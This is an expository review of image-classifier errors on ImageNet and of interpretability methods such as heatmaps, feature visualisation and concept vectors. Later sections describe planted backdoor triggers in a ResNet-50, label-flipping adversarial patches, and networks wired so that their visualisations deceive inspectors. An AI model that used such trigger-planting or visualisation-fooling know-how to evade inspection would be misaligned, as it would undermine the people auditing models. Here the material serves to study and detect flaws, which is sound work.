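One picture in Vasudevan and colleagues' review is labeled "syringe", but the network classified it as "hamster". The animal in the picture is a chinchilla, which has no ImageNet class, so "hamster" was the closest label available. The panel attributed 14.3% of the 378 remaining errors to similar causes. People who must choose from the same list have the same problem. Kisel and colleagues show a picture originally labeled "breakwater", which GPT-4o labeled "seagull". ImageNet has no seagull class either, and the annotators' new labels were "albatross" and "mountain".

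Hendrycks and colleagues built a test set, ImageNet-O, from 2,000 photographs of things outside the 1,000 standard ImageNet classes. They started with a larger version of ImageNet, which has about 22,000 classes, and removed the standard ones. They kept photographs that ResNet-50 assigned to a standard class with high confidence, then selected clear ones by hand. For example, the test set includes *Tyrannosaurus rex*, which looks something like the standard class "triceratops".

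The researchers tested whether low confidence can pick out the unlisted things when they are mixed with ordinary ImageNet pictures. They ranked all the pictures by the classifier's confidence, from lowest to highest, and computed the area under the precision-recall curve. This score is 100% if every unlisted thing comes before every listed one, and about 16.67% if the order is random. ResNet-50 scored 16.2%, which is unsurprising because the researchers used its confidence to choose which pictures to include. A vision transformer scored only 24.8%, which is more telling because it played no part in the selection.

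Softmax has to answer from the list, but it does not have to be confident, since it could give each of 1,000 classes 0.1%. The trouble is that its confidence reflects only one class's lead over the others. An alternative is to give each class an independent score, using the sigmoid function:

$$s_c=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z_c}}$$

Here $z_c$ is the logit of class $c$. With logits of 6, 3 and 1, the three scores are 99.8%, 95.3% and 73.1%. With logits of −3, −6 and −8, they are 4.7%, 0.2% and 0.03%. Independent scores can therefore indicate several objects or none, whereas softmax gives the top class 94.65% in both cases.

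A network with independent scores can reliably report several objects, or none, only if training teaches it to. Beyer and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with independent scores on ImageNet, which raised its ReaL accuracy from 82.5% to 83.0% in a standard training run. But each picture still had exactly one label, so training treated a barn behind a labelled ox as absent, and no picture counted as containing nothing on the list. Teaching a network to report several objects or none would require changing the labels as well as the scoring formula.

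Replacing softmax after training does not help much either. Hendrycks and colleagues ranked the ImageNet-O pictures by the largest logit, the raw score before normalisation, instead of by confidence. The results were slightly worse across more than ten networks. At least for networks trained with softmax, unlisted objects do not seem to stand out by having low raw scores.

Letting a network abstain when its confidence is below a threshold would prevent many ordinary errors, but it would not catch the pictures in ImageNet-O, which were chosen because a network labeled them with high confidence. Hendrycks and colleagues note that adding a "none of these" class would require extra training pictures of objects outside the listed classes. They also tested a network with a separate output trained to estimate its own confidence, which scored 14.3% on ImageNet-O, about two points below the ordinary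 method.

Multimodal language models can write any word, so only their instructions limit them to the listed classes. Kisel and colleagues gave GPT-4o all 1,000 class names and told it to choose one. It answered with something else for 4.0% of the pictures with one listed object and for 16.4% of those with none. The rates for Qwen3-VL, an open model, were 9.3% and 24.2%. Both models gave unlisted answers more often when no listed class applied, but even then they usually chose a listed class.

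### Errors on pictures with one agreed label

Faulty labels cannot explain errors on pictures that annotators have checked and found to contain a single listed object. Volkov and colleagues identified 28,685 such test photographs whose original labels were correct. EVA-02, the most accurate model on these, still mislabelled 3.1%, or nearly 900. Some of these errors are probably confusions between similar breeds or species, but strong networks also make cruder mistakes. Vasudevan and colleagues had earlier collected 68 pictures on which at least three of four strong models made major errors, and verified that none of the wrong answers fitted anything in the picture. The best of the other networks they tried labelled 42 of the 68 correctly.

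This explanation is weakest for ImageNet-A, where graduate students had removed pictures containing more than one of the collection's classes. Volkov and colleagues still estimate that at least 433 of its 7,500 labels, or about 6%, are wrong. They counted how often two strong models agreed on an answer that contradicted the label, and attributed the excess over ordinary ImageNet to bad labels. The estimate is too high if strong models share more mistakes on difficult pictures. Even if it is right, bad labels explain only a small share of the errors, since an ordinary ResNet-50 misclassifies about 98% of the collection.

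Using their program, Peychev and colleagues could explain at most half of the best models' errors on ImageNet-A. On ordinary ImageNet, they explained up to 85% of the errors that remained after counting any listed object in the picture as correct. A lenient reviewer might accept "stone wall" for the garter snake beside some stones, but probably not a confident "volcano" for a stingray.

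## Heatmaps that show which pixels affected a prediction

Li and colleagues suspected that the surroundings caused labels such as "volcano" and "park bench", partly because Grad-CAM heatmaps for those labels highlighted the surroundings. Grad-CAM is one of several attribution methods, which score each pixel or region of a picture by its effect on a prediction. People usually view the scores as a heatmap over the photograph. The methods define "effect" differently, so two heatmaps of the same prediction can disagree even if both are computed correctly.

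### Gradients and integrated gradients

In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) made heatmaps from the gradient of a class's logit, which is how fast the logit changes as each pixel value changes. If a classifier multiplied each pixel value by a fixed weight and added up the results, the weights would show how much each pixel mattered. A deep network behaves almost like that classifier for very small changes to one photograph, with the gradient as the weights. A single backward pass through the network gives the gradient for every pixel. They plotted the gradient's size and ignored its sign, so a bright spot marks a pixel where a small change would strongly raise or lower the logit.

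Gradient heatmaps can miss important inputs because a large change to an input can affect the output even when a small change does not. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of the function $f(x)=1-\max(0,1-x)$, which rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$ and then stays at 1. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so a gradient heatmap would assign $x$ no importance, although setting $x$ to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0.

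Their remedy, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline image, usually a black one, and moves in a straight line to the real picture, adding up the gradients on the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x)=(x_i-x'_i)\int_0^1\frac{\partial F\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here $x_i$ is the value of pixel $i$, $x'_i$ is its value in the baseline, $F$ is the network's output for the class, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the picture). In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half, so the integral is 0.5. The attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals the whole change in output. In general, the scores of all the pixels add up to $F(x)-F(x')$, a property called completeness.

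Completeness fixes the total credit but not how to divide it among the inputs. Suppose the output is the smaller of two inputs, which are 1 and 3, and the baseline for both is 0. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input. The Shapley-Shubik method, which comes from economics, switches the inputs on in every possible order and averages each input's effect on the output. It gives each input half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring either answer is "somewhat subjective".

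They also argued that integrated gradients is the only method of its type that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that later work found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and offers four other sets of conditions that single the method out. Such proofs are useful for choosing between formulas, but they don't show that a heatmap will help a person understand the network better. The baseline can also hide pixels the network relies on. With a black baseline, $x_i-x'_i$ is zero for every black pixel, so a black cat on a white sofa would get almost no heat even if the network relied on it entirely.

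### Grad-CAM

Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, worked with the feature maps of the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. For a class $c$ with logit $y^c$, and feature maps $A^k$ with $Z$ positions each, Grad-CAM computes

$$\alpha_k^c=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j}\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}},\qquad L^c=\max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

The weight $\alpha_k^c$ is the average effect of map $k$ on the logit. The heatmap $L^c$ is the weighted sum of the maps, with negative values set to zero, so it shows only regions that raise the score. In a ResNet-50, $\alpha_k^c$ is the class weight $w_{c,k}$ up to a constant factor, and the heatmap is a 7 by 7 grid of local scores that software stretches to the size of the photograph.

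Take an invented picture with only 2 by 2 positions, a lynx at the top left and planks everywhere else. One feature map responds to fur and one to planks:

$$A^{\text{fur}}=\begin{pmatrix}4&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix},\qquad A^{\text{plank}}=\begin{pmatrix}0&3\\3&3\end{pmatrix}$$

The weights for "park bench" are −0.2 for fur and 0.8 for planks. For "lynx" they are 1 and −0.1. The weighted sums, before the negative values become zero, are

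$$\text{bench: }\begin{pmatrix}-0.8&2.4\\2.4&2.4\end{pmatrix},\qquad \text{lynx: }\begin{pmatrix}4&-0.3\\-0.3&-0.3\end{pmatrix}$$

Averaging the four positions gives a logit of 1.6 for "park bench" and 0.775 for "lynx", so "park bench" gets a probability of about 70% if these are the only classes. The heatmap for "park bench" highlights only the planks, and the heatmap for "lynx" highlights only the fur. Both are correct because each heatmap concerns one label. Someone who saw only the bench map might think that the network had missed the animal, and someone who saw only the lynx map might think that it had labelled the picture correctly. The lynx map even has the higher peak, 4 against 2.4, even though the network chose "park bench".

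In an extreme example, Selvaraju and colleagues imperceptibly altered a photograph of a cat and a dog until VGG-16 labelled it "airliner" with a confidence above 0.9999. The probability of "boxer", the dog's breed, fell from 0.40 to about 10⁻²⁰, but Grad-CAM for "boxer" still highlighted the dog. They reasonably present this as evidence that the method is robust, but it also means that a neat heatmap for a label doesn't show that the network came close to predicting that label.

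### Covering parts of the picture

The most direct way to measure a region's effect is to cover it up. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, moved a grey square across a photograph and recorded the network's output at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and if the ball was still visible, the top label became "tennis ball". In a photograph of a car, the strongest late feature map responded to text on the bodywork, but covering the wheel had the largest effect on the label. The strongest response inside a network is therefore not necessarily the one that most affects its output.

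*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which covers many regions of an image at once. It divides the image into patches of similar neighbouring pixels (superpixels) and greys out random selections of them. It then runs the classifier on each altered copy and fits a weighted sum that predicts the class probability from which patches are present. Copies closer to the original count for more in the fit. The patches with the largest positive weights form the explanation. LIME treats the classifier as a black box, so it works on any model, but explaining one prediction of Google's Inception network took around ten minutes at the time.

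Grad-CAM needs only one forward pass and part of a backward pass. Selvaraju and colleagues compared its scores with the effects of masking patches in 2,510 photographs and found a rank correlation of 0.254. Two of the other methods they tried had lower correlations, 0.168 and 0.220, but 0.254 is still low on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Grad-CAM and masking can therefore rank the regions of a photograph quite differently.

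### Snow and copyright tags

Ribeiro and colleagues also gave the best-known example of using a heatmap to expose a bad classifier. They trained a simple classifier on features from Inception to tell wolves from huskies. They used only 20 training photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the image.

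Researchers deliberately trained a classifier to rely on snow, then showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, two of them wrong. They asked the students whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it worked, then showed them the same pictures with LIME explanations. The number of students who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow or the background rose from 12 to 25. Because the flaw was deliberate, the experiment is evidence about what people can learn from an explanation, but not about how often networks learn to use snow. Also, no control group answered the questions twice without seeing explanations, and nearly half of the students already suspected the snow before they saw any.

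*Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes a flaw that arose by accident. Clever Hans was a horse who seemed to understand questions but, as Steinmann and colleagues recount, took his cues from the questioners' faces. Lapuschkin and colleagues examined a deep network and a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of model that summarises small image patches. Some of the same researchers had already compared these two kinds of model in *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015). Both models in the 2019 study were trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs, and both were very accurate on horses.

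The researchers made heatmaps with layer-wise relevance propagation, which distributes a model's output score back through the model to the pixels, so that the pixel scores add up to the output score. The deep network's heatmap highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's highlighted the lower left corner, where a tag named the photograph's source. About one fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag.

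Lapuschkin and colleagues then edited the pictures. Removing the tag greatly lowered the Fisher vector classifier's "horse" score but barely affected the deep network's. Pasting the tag onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the Fisher vector classifier's prediction from "car" to "horse". These edits are much stronger evidence than the heatmap, but nobody might have thought to make them without it.

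The deep network also had a flaw, which the researchers missed when they looked through heatmaps for all 20 classes. They found it only by using a program that groups similar heatmaps, which makes unusual patterns stand out. For some aeroplane pictures, the heatmaps highlighted the borders, where software had added pixels to make the image square. Around aeroplanes, this padding was mostly plain blue sky. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output.

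A heatmap can also help researchers fix a biased classifier. Selvaraju and colleagues trained VGG-16 on 250 search-engine pictures of doctors and 250 of nurses to tell the two apart. Grad-CAM heatmaps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and in the training pictures 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added pictures of female doctors and male nurses, keeping the total number of pictures the same, accuracy on a more balanced test rose from 82% to 90%.

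### Heatmaps of networks that have learned nothing

A convincing heatmap of an animal's outline can look similar to the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed two tests to identify heatmap methods that behave like edge detectors.

Two tests check whether a method's heatmaps depend on what the network learned. The first replaces the network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compares the heatmaps before and after. The second trains another network on shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of them, then compares its heatmaps with the original network's. Because the shuffled labels are unrelated to the pictures, this network does no better than guessing on new pictures. If the heatmaps hardly change in either test, they cannot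 be explaining what the original network learned.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed. Guided Backpropagation, a version of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network, failed, and so did a combination of it with Grad-CAM. Their heatmaps stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. (Grad-CAM's pass was not quite clean, since by one of the four similarity measures its maps changed about as little as those of the failing methods.)

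Randomising the network's last layers scrambled the positive and negative scores from integrated gradients almost immediately, but the outline of a bird remained visible after the researchers had randomised many more layers. The outline remained because the method multiplies the gradients by the difference between the picture and the baseline. Adebayo and colleagues warn that an analyst could easily mistake a map from a network trained on random labels for a genuine explanation.

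Later studies disputed how much the checks prove. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that, of the methods it tested, all those that leave the gradients unmodified do respond to random weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objected more fundamentally that the results depend on the pictures. It trained networks on pictures of two objects, such as a digit and a shape, to label one or the other. Here even Guided Backpropagation highlighted the object that determined the label, and its maps differed visibly from those of a random network. The objection has some merit, because if a photograph contains a single object, a faithful heatmap and a drawing of the object's edges may look much the same, and the test can't distinguish them. Still, a method whose output doesn't change when the network's weights are randomized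 is a poor choice for finding out why a photograph got the wrong label.

The randomisation test has since become routine. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a technical review, lists both versions as ways to evaluate a method. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied the version with random weights to a transformer designed to be interpretable patch by patch, and the heatmaps changed substantially. This shows that the heatmaps depend on the model's weights, but a method could pass the test and still highlight the wrong region.

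### Looking for a flaw without knowing what it is

The students in the husky study could see snow in the pictures and knew that backgrounds can mislead a classifier. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested a harder situation, in which an engineer receives a flawed model and doesn't know what is wrong with it. They added a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training pictures of a single class. The tasks were estimating age from hand X-rays, grading arthritis from knee X-rays, and naming dog breeds.

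To check that a model used the signal, they added it to pictures the model had assigned to other classes. They called a model spurious if more than 85% of these pictures switched to the planted class, and normal if fewer than 10% did. They then compared each heatmap with an ideal one that highlighted only the planted tag, using a similarity score where 1 is a perfect match. SmoothGrad, in the table, averages the gradient maps of several noisy copies of the picture.

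| Method | Hand X-rays, model uses tag | Hand X-rays, model ignores tag | Dog breeds, model uses tag | Dog breeds, model ignores tag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.81 |

All four methods highlighted the tag when the model relied on it, and only somewhat less when the model ignored it. For dog breeds, the plain gradient matched the tag slightly better in the model that did not use it. An engineer could therefore blame a tag that had no influence on the label. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background.

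Adebayo and colleagues also compared the two models' heatmaps on pictures without a tag. An engineer who doesn't know about the tag might look only at pictures like these. The researchers conclude that these maps gave no sign of the problem, although three of the methods had similarity scores of 0.35 to 0.39 for hand X-rays. They class those scores as weak similarity, so the flawed model's maps did look different. But the engineer has no sound model to compare with, and a heatmap can't highlight a tag that isn't in the picture.

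In another experiment, 200 people rated from 1 to 5 whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. Participants who saw no explanations gave the flawed classifier a median rating of 4. Those who saw SmoothGrad heatmaps gave it a median of 3, whether or not the researchers had warned them about possible spurious signals. The heatmaps seem to have made people doubt the model more but not reject it.

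*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a different way to compare explanation methods on unknown signals and concludes that some of the methods may be effective. The copyright tag is a real example of heatmaps revealing a flaw that nobody was looking for. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) points out that the organisers and participants of the PASCAL VOC challenge had overlooked the tags for years, and that an explanation can expose such a flaw from a single test picture.

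These results are compatible. The tag was visible, stood in a corner far from the horse, and appeared in about one in five horse pictures, so anyone who looked at a few heatmaps would probably come across it. The padding around the aeroplanes was less conspicuous, and the same researchers missed it. This fits Adebayo and colleagues' advice to confirm a suspicion by computing heatmaps for pictures that contain the suspected signal and for the class it accompanies.

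### Pictures with holes in them

A common test of a heatmap is to delete the pixels with the highest scores and see how far the class score falls. A large fall is supposed to mean that the heatmap found the right pixels. Sundararajan and colleagues object that the score may fall only because the network has never seen pictures with holes in them. LIME's grey patches and Zeiler and Fergus's grey square have the same problem. When the square covers a dog's face and the prediction changes from "pomeranian" to "tennis ball", the square itself may cause part of the change. Deletion can also mislead in the opposite direction, because a network may stay confident even when people cannot recognise anything in the few scattered pixels that remain.

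Comparing the heatmap with a hand-drawn box around the object also doesn't show whether the heatmap is accurate, because the surroundings may really have influenced the network. Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of a test that would distinguish faults in the network from faults in the heatmap or the effects of altering the picture, so they chose their method by its mathematical properties.

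Integrated gradients only partly avoids the problem. With a black baseline, the path from the baseline to the photograph consists of darkened copies of it, and the darkest copies are also unlike ordinary training pictures.

### Combining heatmaps across a dataset

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) presents OSCAR, which looks for a suspected shortcut by comparing heatmaps from three models instead of interpreting them one at a time. In one experiment, the model under test learned to recognise blond hair from 10,000 photographs of faces. All but 25 of the blond people were women, and all but 25 of the others were men. The second model learned the same task from more balanced data, and the third learned to recognise gender.

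OSCAR divides each Grad-CAM heatmap into regions, ranks the regions by heat and takes each region's median rank over the test pictures. It then computes how closely the tested model's ranking agrees with the gender model's, after removing what the balanced model's ranking explains. This partial correlation was between 0.85 and 0.97 for faces and between 0.76 and 0.92 for chest X-rays, where the task was to detect fluid around the lungs and the shortcut was the patient's sex. As the researchers added training pictures that were exceptions to the shortcut, the correlation fell towards zero for X-rays and below zero for faces.

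A simple classifier could read gender from the face models' internal features almost equally well whether the training data was skewed or balanced. But the OSCAR correlation changed, so it seems to reflect what a model relies on and not just what information it contains.

Achara and colleagues also intervened on the network by rescaling each position just before the final averaging step, using different factors for regions associated with gender and regions associated with the intended task. For a ResNet-50 on faces, accuracy on the combination of hair colour and gender with the worst results rose from 20.79% to 74.8%. With randomly displaced maps, it averaged about 21%. This is good evidence that the original map had found regions that mattered. For X-rays, accuracy with the same type of network rose only from 25.87% to 30.25%, and with another network it fell slightly. The researchers suggest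 that this is because the fluid does not appear in a fixed place.

OSCAR requires the user to name the suspected attribute and have labels for it, so it doesn't help an engineer find an unknown flaw. The images must also be aligned, with eyes or lungs in roughly the same position in each. ImageNet photographs aren't aligned this way, because an object such as a lynx can appear anywhere in the frame.

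### From a place to a reason

If the method is sound, heat on the wooden bridge means that those pixels raised the logit for "park bench". But the same pixels contain a brown colour, a wood texture and a row of parallel edges, and they also indicate an outdoor scene. The heatmap could look the same whichever of these the network used, and a sharper heatmap would not help, because the properties occupy the same place. Other properties have no particular place, as with a model Ribeiro and colleagues mention that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", which no selection of patches could explain.

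A heatmap also doesn't show what the network would do with a different picture. In the 2 by 2 example, fur counted against "park bench", so setting the fur map to zero would raise the bench logit from 1.6 to 1.8. The bench map is nevertheless blank over the lynx, because Grad-CAM hides negative scores. Even a map that included them would be an uncertain guide in a real network, where changing one region also alters the features computed for its neighbours.

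Lapuschkin and colleagues pasted the tag onto an image of a car and got the prediction "horse", so they could say that the tag alone was enough to produce it. A comparable experiment for the lynx would use two edited copies of the photograph, one with the bridge repainted as smooth concrete and the other with the planks kept but the scenery replaced, to see which change makes the "park bench" prediction go away.

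## Finding out what a network's internal features respond to

To find out which property of a highlighted region mattered, some researchers start by working out what makes one of the network's internal features respond. They can then test their guess by adding the property to a photograph, or removing it, and checking whether the label changes.

### Pictures that excite a neuron

Each feature map in a CNN comes from one unit, which researchers call a neuron. The simplest way to study a neuron is to run thousands of photographs through the network and look at the ones that activate it most. If they all show wooden slats, the neuron probably responds to slats. But if the photographs also all show a lawn, you can't tell from looking at them which of the two the neuron responds to.

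*Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) describes a way to find out what a feature responds to in an image encoder connected to a language model. The researchers feed the encoder a blank white picture, artificially increase one feature's activation and have the language model describe the picture. Since the picture is blank, the description should depend on that feature alone. Raising the feature changes the description, but this can't show that a classifier uses the feature to choose its labels.

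Feature visualisation needs no photographs at all. It keeps the network's weights fixed and changes the pixels, starting from random noise. At each step, every pixel moves a little in the direction that raises the value $f_k$ of the chosen neuron:

$$x\leftarrow x+\eta\,\frac{\partial f_k(x)}{\partial x}$$

Here $x$ is the image and $\eta$ is a small step size. After many steps, the noise turns into a pattern that strongly activates the neuron, such as feathers or a dog's snout.

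The same procedure works for a combination of neurons. Let $h$ be the list of all the neurons' values at one position, called an activation vector, and $v$ the combination of interest. Maximising the product $h\cdot v$ alone can favour an image that excites all the neurons at once. *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases* (Carter, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) therefore also multiplies by a power of the cosine of the angle between $h$ and $v$. Suppose $v=(1,0)$. The product alone is 4 for $h=(4,4)$ and 3 for $h=(3,0)$. Multiplying by the cosine once changes these scores to 2.83 and 3, so the image that excites only the intended neuron now scores higher.

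### A baseball and a great white shark

Carter and colleagues used this method to build activation atlases, which map whole layers of InceptionV1, a CNN trained on ImageNet. They ran one million training photographs through the network and recorded the activation vector at one random position in each. A program then arranged the vectors on a plane so that similar ones lay close together. The researchers drew a grid over the plane, averaged the vectors in each cell and made one synthetic image from each average.

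They also estimated how much each cell contributes to each class by multiplying the cell's activation vector by the gradient of the class's logit. In a middle layer, the cells whose synthetic images looked like water and contained no animals supported "starfish", "stingray" and "hippopotamus". This suggests that water alone counts as some evidence for these animals.

To compare two classes, the researchers took the cells that support either one and arranged them by which class they support more. In the comparison of "grey whale" with "great white shark", one cell on the shark side looked like a baseball, and the class it supported most strongly was "baseball". Carter and colleagues concluded that one detector was responding both to red stitching on a white ball and to a shark's white teeth and pink mouth. If so, adding a baseball to a photograph of a grey whale should make the network more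 likely to label it "great white shark".

Pasting a small baseball into the picture changed the top label from "grey whale" to "great white shark", and pasting in a larger one changed it to "baseball".

An example with invented numbers shows why the size matters. Suppose the whale photograph gives logits of 10 for "grey whale", 8 for "great white shark" and 0 for "baseball", and each unit of stitching adds 3 to the shark logit and 6 to the baseball logit. One unit gives 10, 11 and 6, so the network predicts the shark. Three units give 10, 17 and 18, so it predicts the baseball. The shark comes first only because the rest of the photograph already looks fairly shark-like to the network.

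The researchers then tried ten patches of this kind, each on 1,000 training photographs of the relevant class. The patches changed the label to the intended one in about 40% of the photographs, or about half when they chose the best corner and size for each. The researchers also compared every patch with a patch of random noise, to check whether the patches worked merely by covering part of the object.

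One patch was a picture of noodles. The atlas suggested that the network used noodles to tell woks from frying pans. According to OpenAI, whose researchers took part in the project, adding noodles to a corner of an image fooled the network 45% of the time, and some other patches worked up to 93% of the time.

The noodle and baseball examples show different kinds of error. Noodles don't look like any part of a wok, but they often appear in one, so they are a spurious feature. A baseball has nothing to do with sharks and affects the shark label only because its stitching resembles a shark's mouth. Carter (2019), announcing the atlases for Google, also described the shark case as a shortcut, but it seems closer to a core feature that the network detects too loosely. The "park bench" label on the lynx photograph could be either kind.

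In both cases, changing the picture changed the prediction. The evidence is still narrow because the researchers tested one network and chose which classes to compare. They note that many comparisons yield no such patch.

### Visualisations that mislead

The baseball experiment would be good evidence even if the atlas had been right only by luck. A synthetic image without such an experiment is much weaker evidence. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) showed this in *Don't trust your eyes* by building networks whose visualisations are false.

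They took a neuron $F$ that responds to feathers and a neuron $D$ that responds to doughnuts. They also trained a small classifier $E$ to output 1 for photographs and 0 for the synthetic images that arise during feature visualisation. In essence, they then wired up a new neuron $A$ as follows, with $k$ a very large number:

$$B=\max(0,\,D-kE),\qquad C=\max(0,\,F-k(1-E)),\qquad A=B+C$$

For a photograph, $E=1$ forces $B$ to zero, so $A$ equals $F$ and responds to feathers. During visualisation, $E=0$ forces $C$ to zero, so $A$ equals $D$ and the synthetic image shows a doughnut. Replacing every neuron in the last layer of InceptionV1 this way lowered its ImageNet accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%. A different method made all 512 neurons in one layer of a ResNet-50 produce nearly the same visualisation without changing the network's accuracy.

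Ordinary networks are unlikely to have been sabotaged, so Geirhos and colleagues also examined an unaltered InceptionV1. They made a synthetic image for each class and compared the activations it caused with those of real photographs, layer by layer. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is that between photographs of different classes. The synthetic images scored close to 0 through the first two thirds of the layers, meaning that a synthetic "cat" was about as similar to photographs of aeroplanes or pizza as to photographs of cats. The scores rose only in the last third.

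Some difference in the earliest layers is harmless, since a synthetic cat doesn't need natural lighting or grain. But the mismatch continued into layers that are supposed to detect parts of objects, where a good synthetic image of a cat should activate the same neurons as a photograph of one. The test covered only visualisations of the class outputs, so it doesn't directly show how far to trust the middle-layer images in an atlas.

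Their mathematical argument is that feature visualisation looks for the inputs that give a neuron its highest and lowest values, and we can infer little from these about the neuron's output in between. Suppose a neuron has a single input between 0 and 1, and its output rises from 0 to 1. The output might stay near 0 until the input reaches 0.99, or jump almost to 1 at 0.01. The extremes are the same in both cases, but at an input of 0.5 the output is near 0 in the first case and near 1 in the second.

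Geirhos and colleagues proved that this problem exists for neural networks in general. For any method of predicting a neuron's behaviour from its extremes, there is a network with the same extremes for which the prediction is off by at least half the neuron's range. In the worst case, then, no such method is more accurate than always guessing the midpoint, though predictions may be better for trained networks. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using visualisations to explore a network but not to confirm a hypothesis about it.

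Visualisations sometimes agree with what researchers know from other evidence. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on images in which landbirds always appeared on land and waterbirds on water. It did badly on birds with the wrong background, and visualisations of its class outputs showed branches and water. After the researchers retrained it to ignore the background, the visualisations showed birds.

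### Looking for flaws that researchers planted

A fairer test of these methods is to give people a network with a known flaw and see whether the visualisations help them find it. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 flaws in a ResNet-50 by altering or relabelling a small share of its training pictures. Four were triggered by a small pasted patch, four by a style applied to the whole picture, such as wood grain, and four by an ordinary object. A smiley patch made the network label the picture "bullfrog" in 95.8% of cases, and a fork made it label the picture "cicada" in 30.8%.

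The researchers first tried 16 attribution methods on 100 pictures that contained a planted trigger patch, and measured how closely each method's heatmap matched the patch's location. Only occlusion, which covers parts of the picture in turn, consistently beat a simple edge detector. LIME, plain gradients and a few others were slightly better than the edge detector on average. The measure is somewhat harsh, since a correct heatmap might highlight only the part of a smiley patch that the network uses. Still, the task was easy, because every picture contained the patch.

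Casper and colleagues then tested nine methods that synthesise or assemble an image of the trigger without access to it. They showed the results to 1,000 people, 100 for each method and 100 for all nine together, and asked them to pick the trigger from eight options, so guessing would succeed 12.5% of the time. The averages below for each kind of trigger are calculated from the published results for the 12 flaws.

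| Images shown | Patches | Styles | Objects | All 12 flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visualisations of the class output, drawn as sums of waves | 12% | 13% | 11% | 12% |
| Visualisations of internal neurons, drawn by a small network | 29% | 10% | 33% | 24% |
| Visualisations of the class output, drawn by a small network | 62% | 6% | 45% | 37% |
| SNAFUE | 29% | 10% | 77% | 39% |
| Robust feature-level adversaries | 51% | 12% | 80% | 47% |
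| All nine methods together | 58% | 8% | 81% | 49% |

Robust feature-level adversaries are patches that an image generator adjusts until they reliably change the label. SNAFUE, one of two new methods in the study, looks for natural pictures that affect the network similarly. Both methods search for something that changes a prediction, which may be why they did well on objects. But even the best method succeeded less than half the time, and an engineer looking for an unknown flaw won't have eight options to choose from. Casper and colleagues add that networks tend to learn planted flaws unusually strongly, so real ones may be harder to find.

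No method worked well for style triggers, which have no outline. Style triggers resemble textures, so synthetic images may be a poor guide to how much a network relies on texture.

### Directions instead of neurons

People also did worse with images of internal neurons than with images of the class output. Casper and colleagues suggest that a network usually recognises a trigger through several neurons at once, and that many of the neurons they visualised had little to do with the trigger.

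Researchers who already suspect that a network responds to a property can look for the combination of activations that represents it. They collect pictures with and without the property, average the activations for each group, and subtract the "without" average from the "with" average. The result is a concept vector, the direction in which the activations move when the property appears. If moving the activations in that direction changes a class's logit, the classifier is sensitive to the property when scoring that class.

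Another common choice is the direction that best separates the two groups, known as a linear probe. Fel and colleagues explain why it can mislead. Suppose, with invented numbers, that adding water to a picture raises one neuron by 2 and another by 1, so the concept vector is (2, 1). For other reasons, the first neuron varies with a variance of 4 and the second with a variance of 0.25. The best separating direction divides each change by the variance, which gives (0.5, 4) and puts little weight on the first neuron. A classifier that used only the first neuron would depend heavily on water, but testing it along the probe's direction would show about a seventh of the effect found with a step of the same length along the concept vector.

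The difference between the concept vector and a probe affected accuracy in their bird experiments. They added a penalty to the training loss for relying on the background direction, then measured accuracy on the combination of bird and background where the classifier did worst. This worst-group accuracy was about 90% when they penalised the concept vector and about 80% when they penalised a probe. Reducing the classifier's use of a direction therefore changed its predictions, and changed them more when the direction correctly represented the background.

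### Sparse autoencoders

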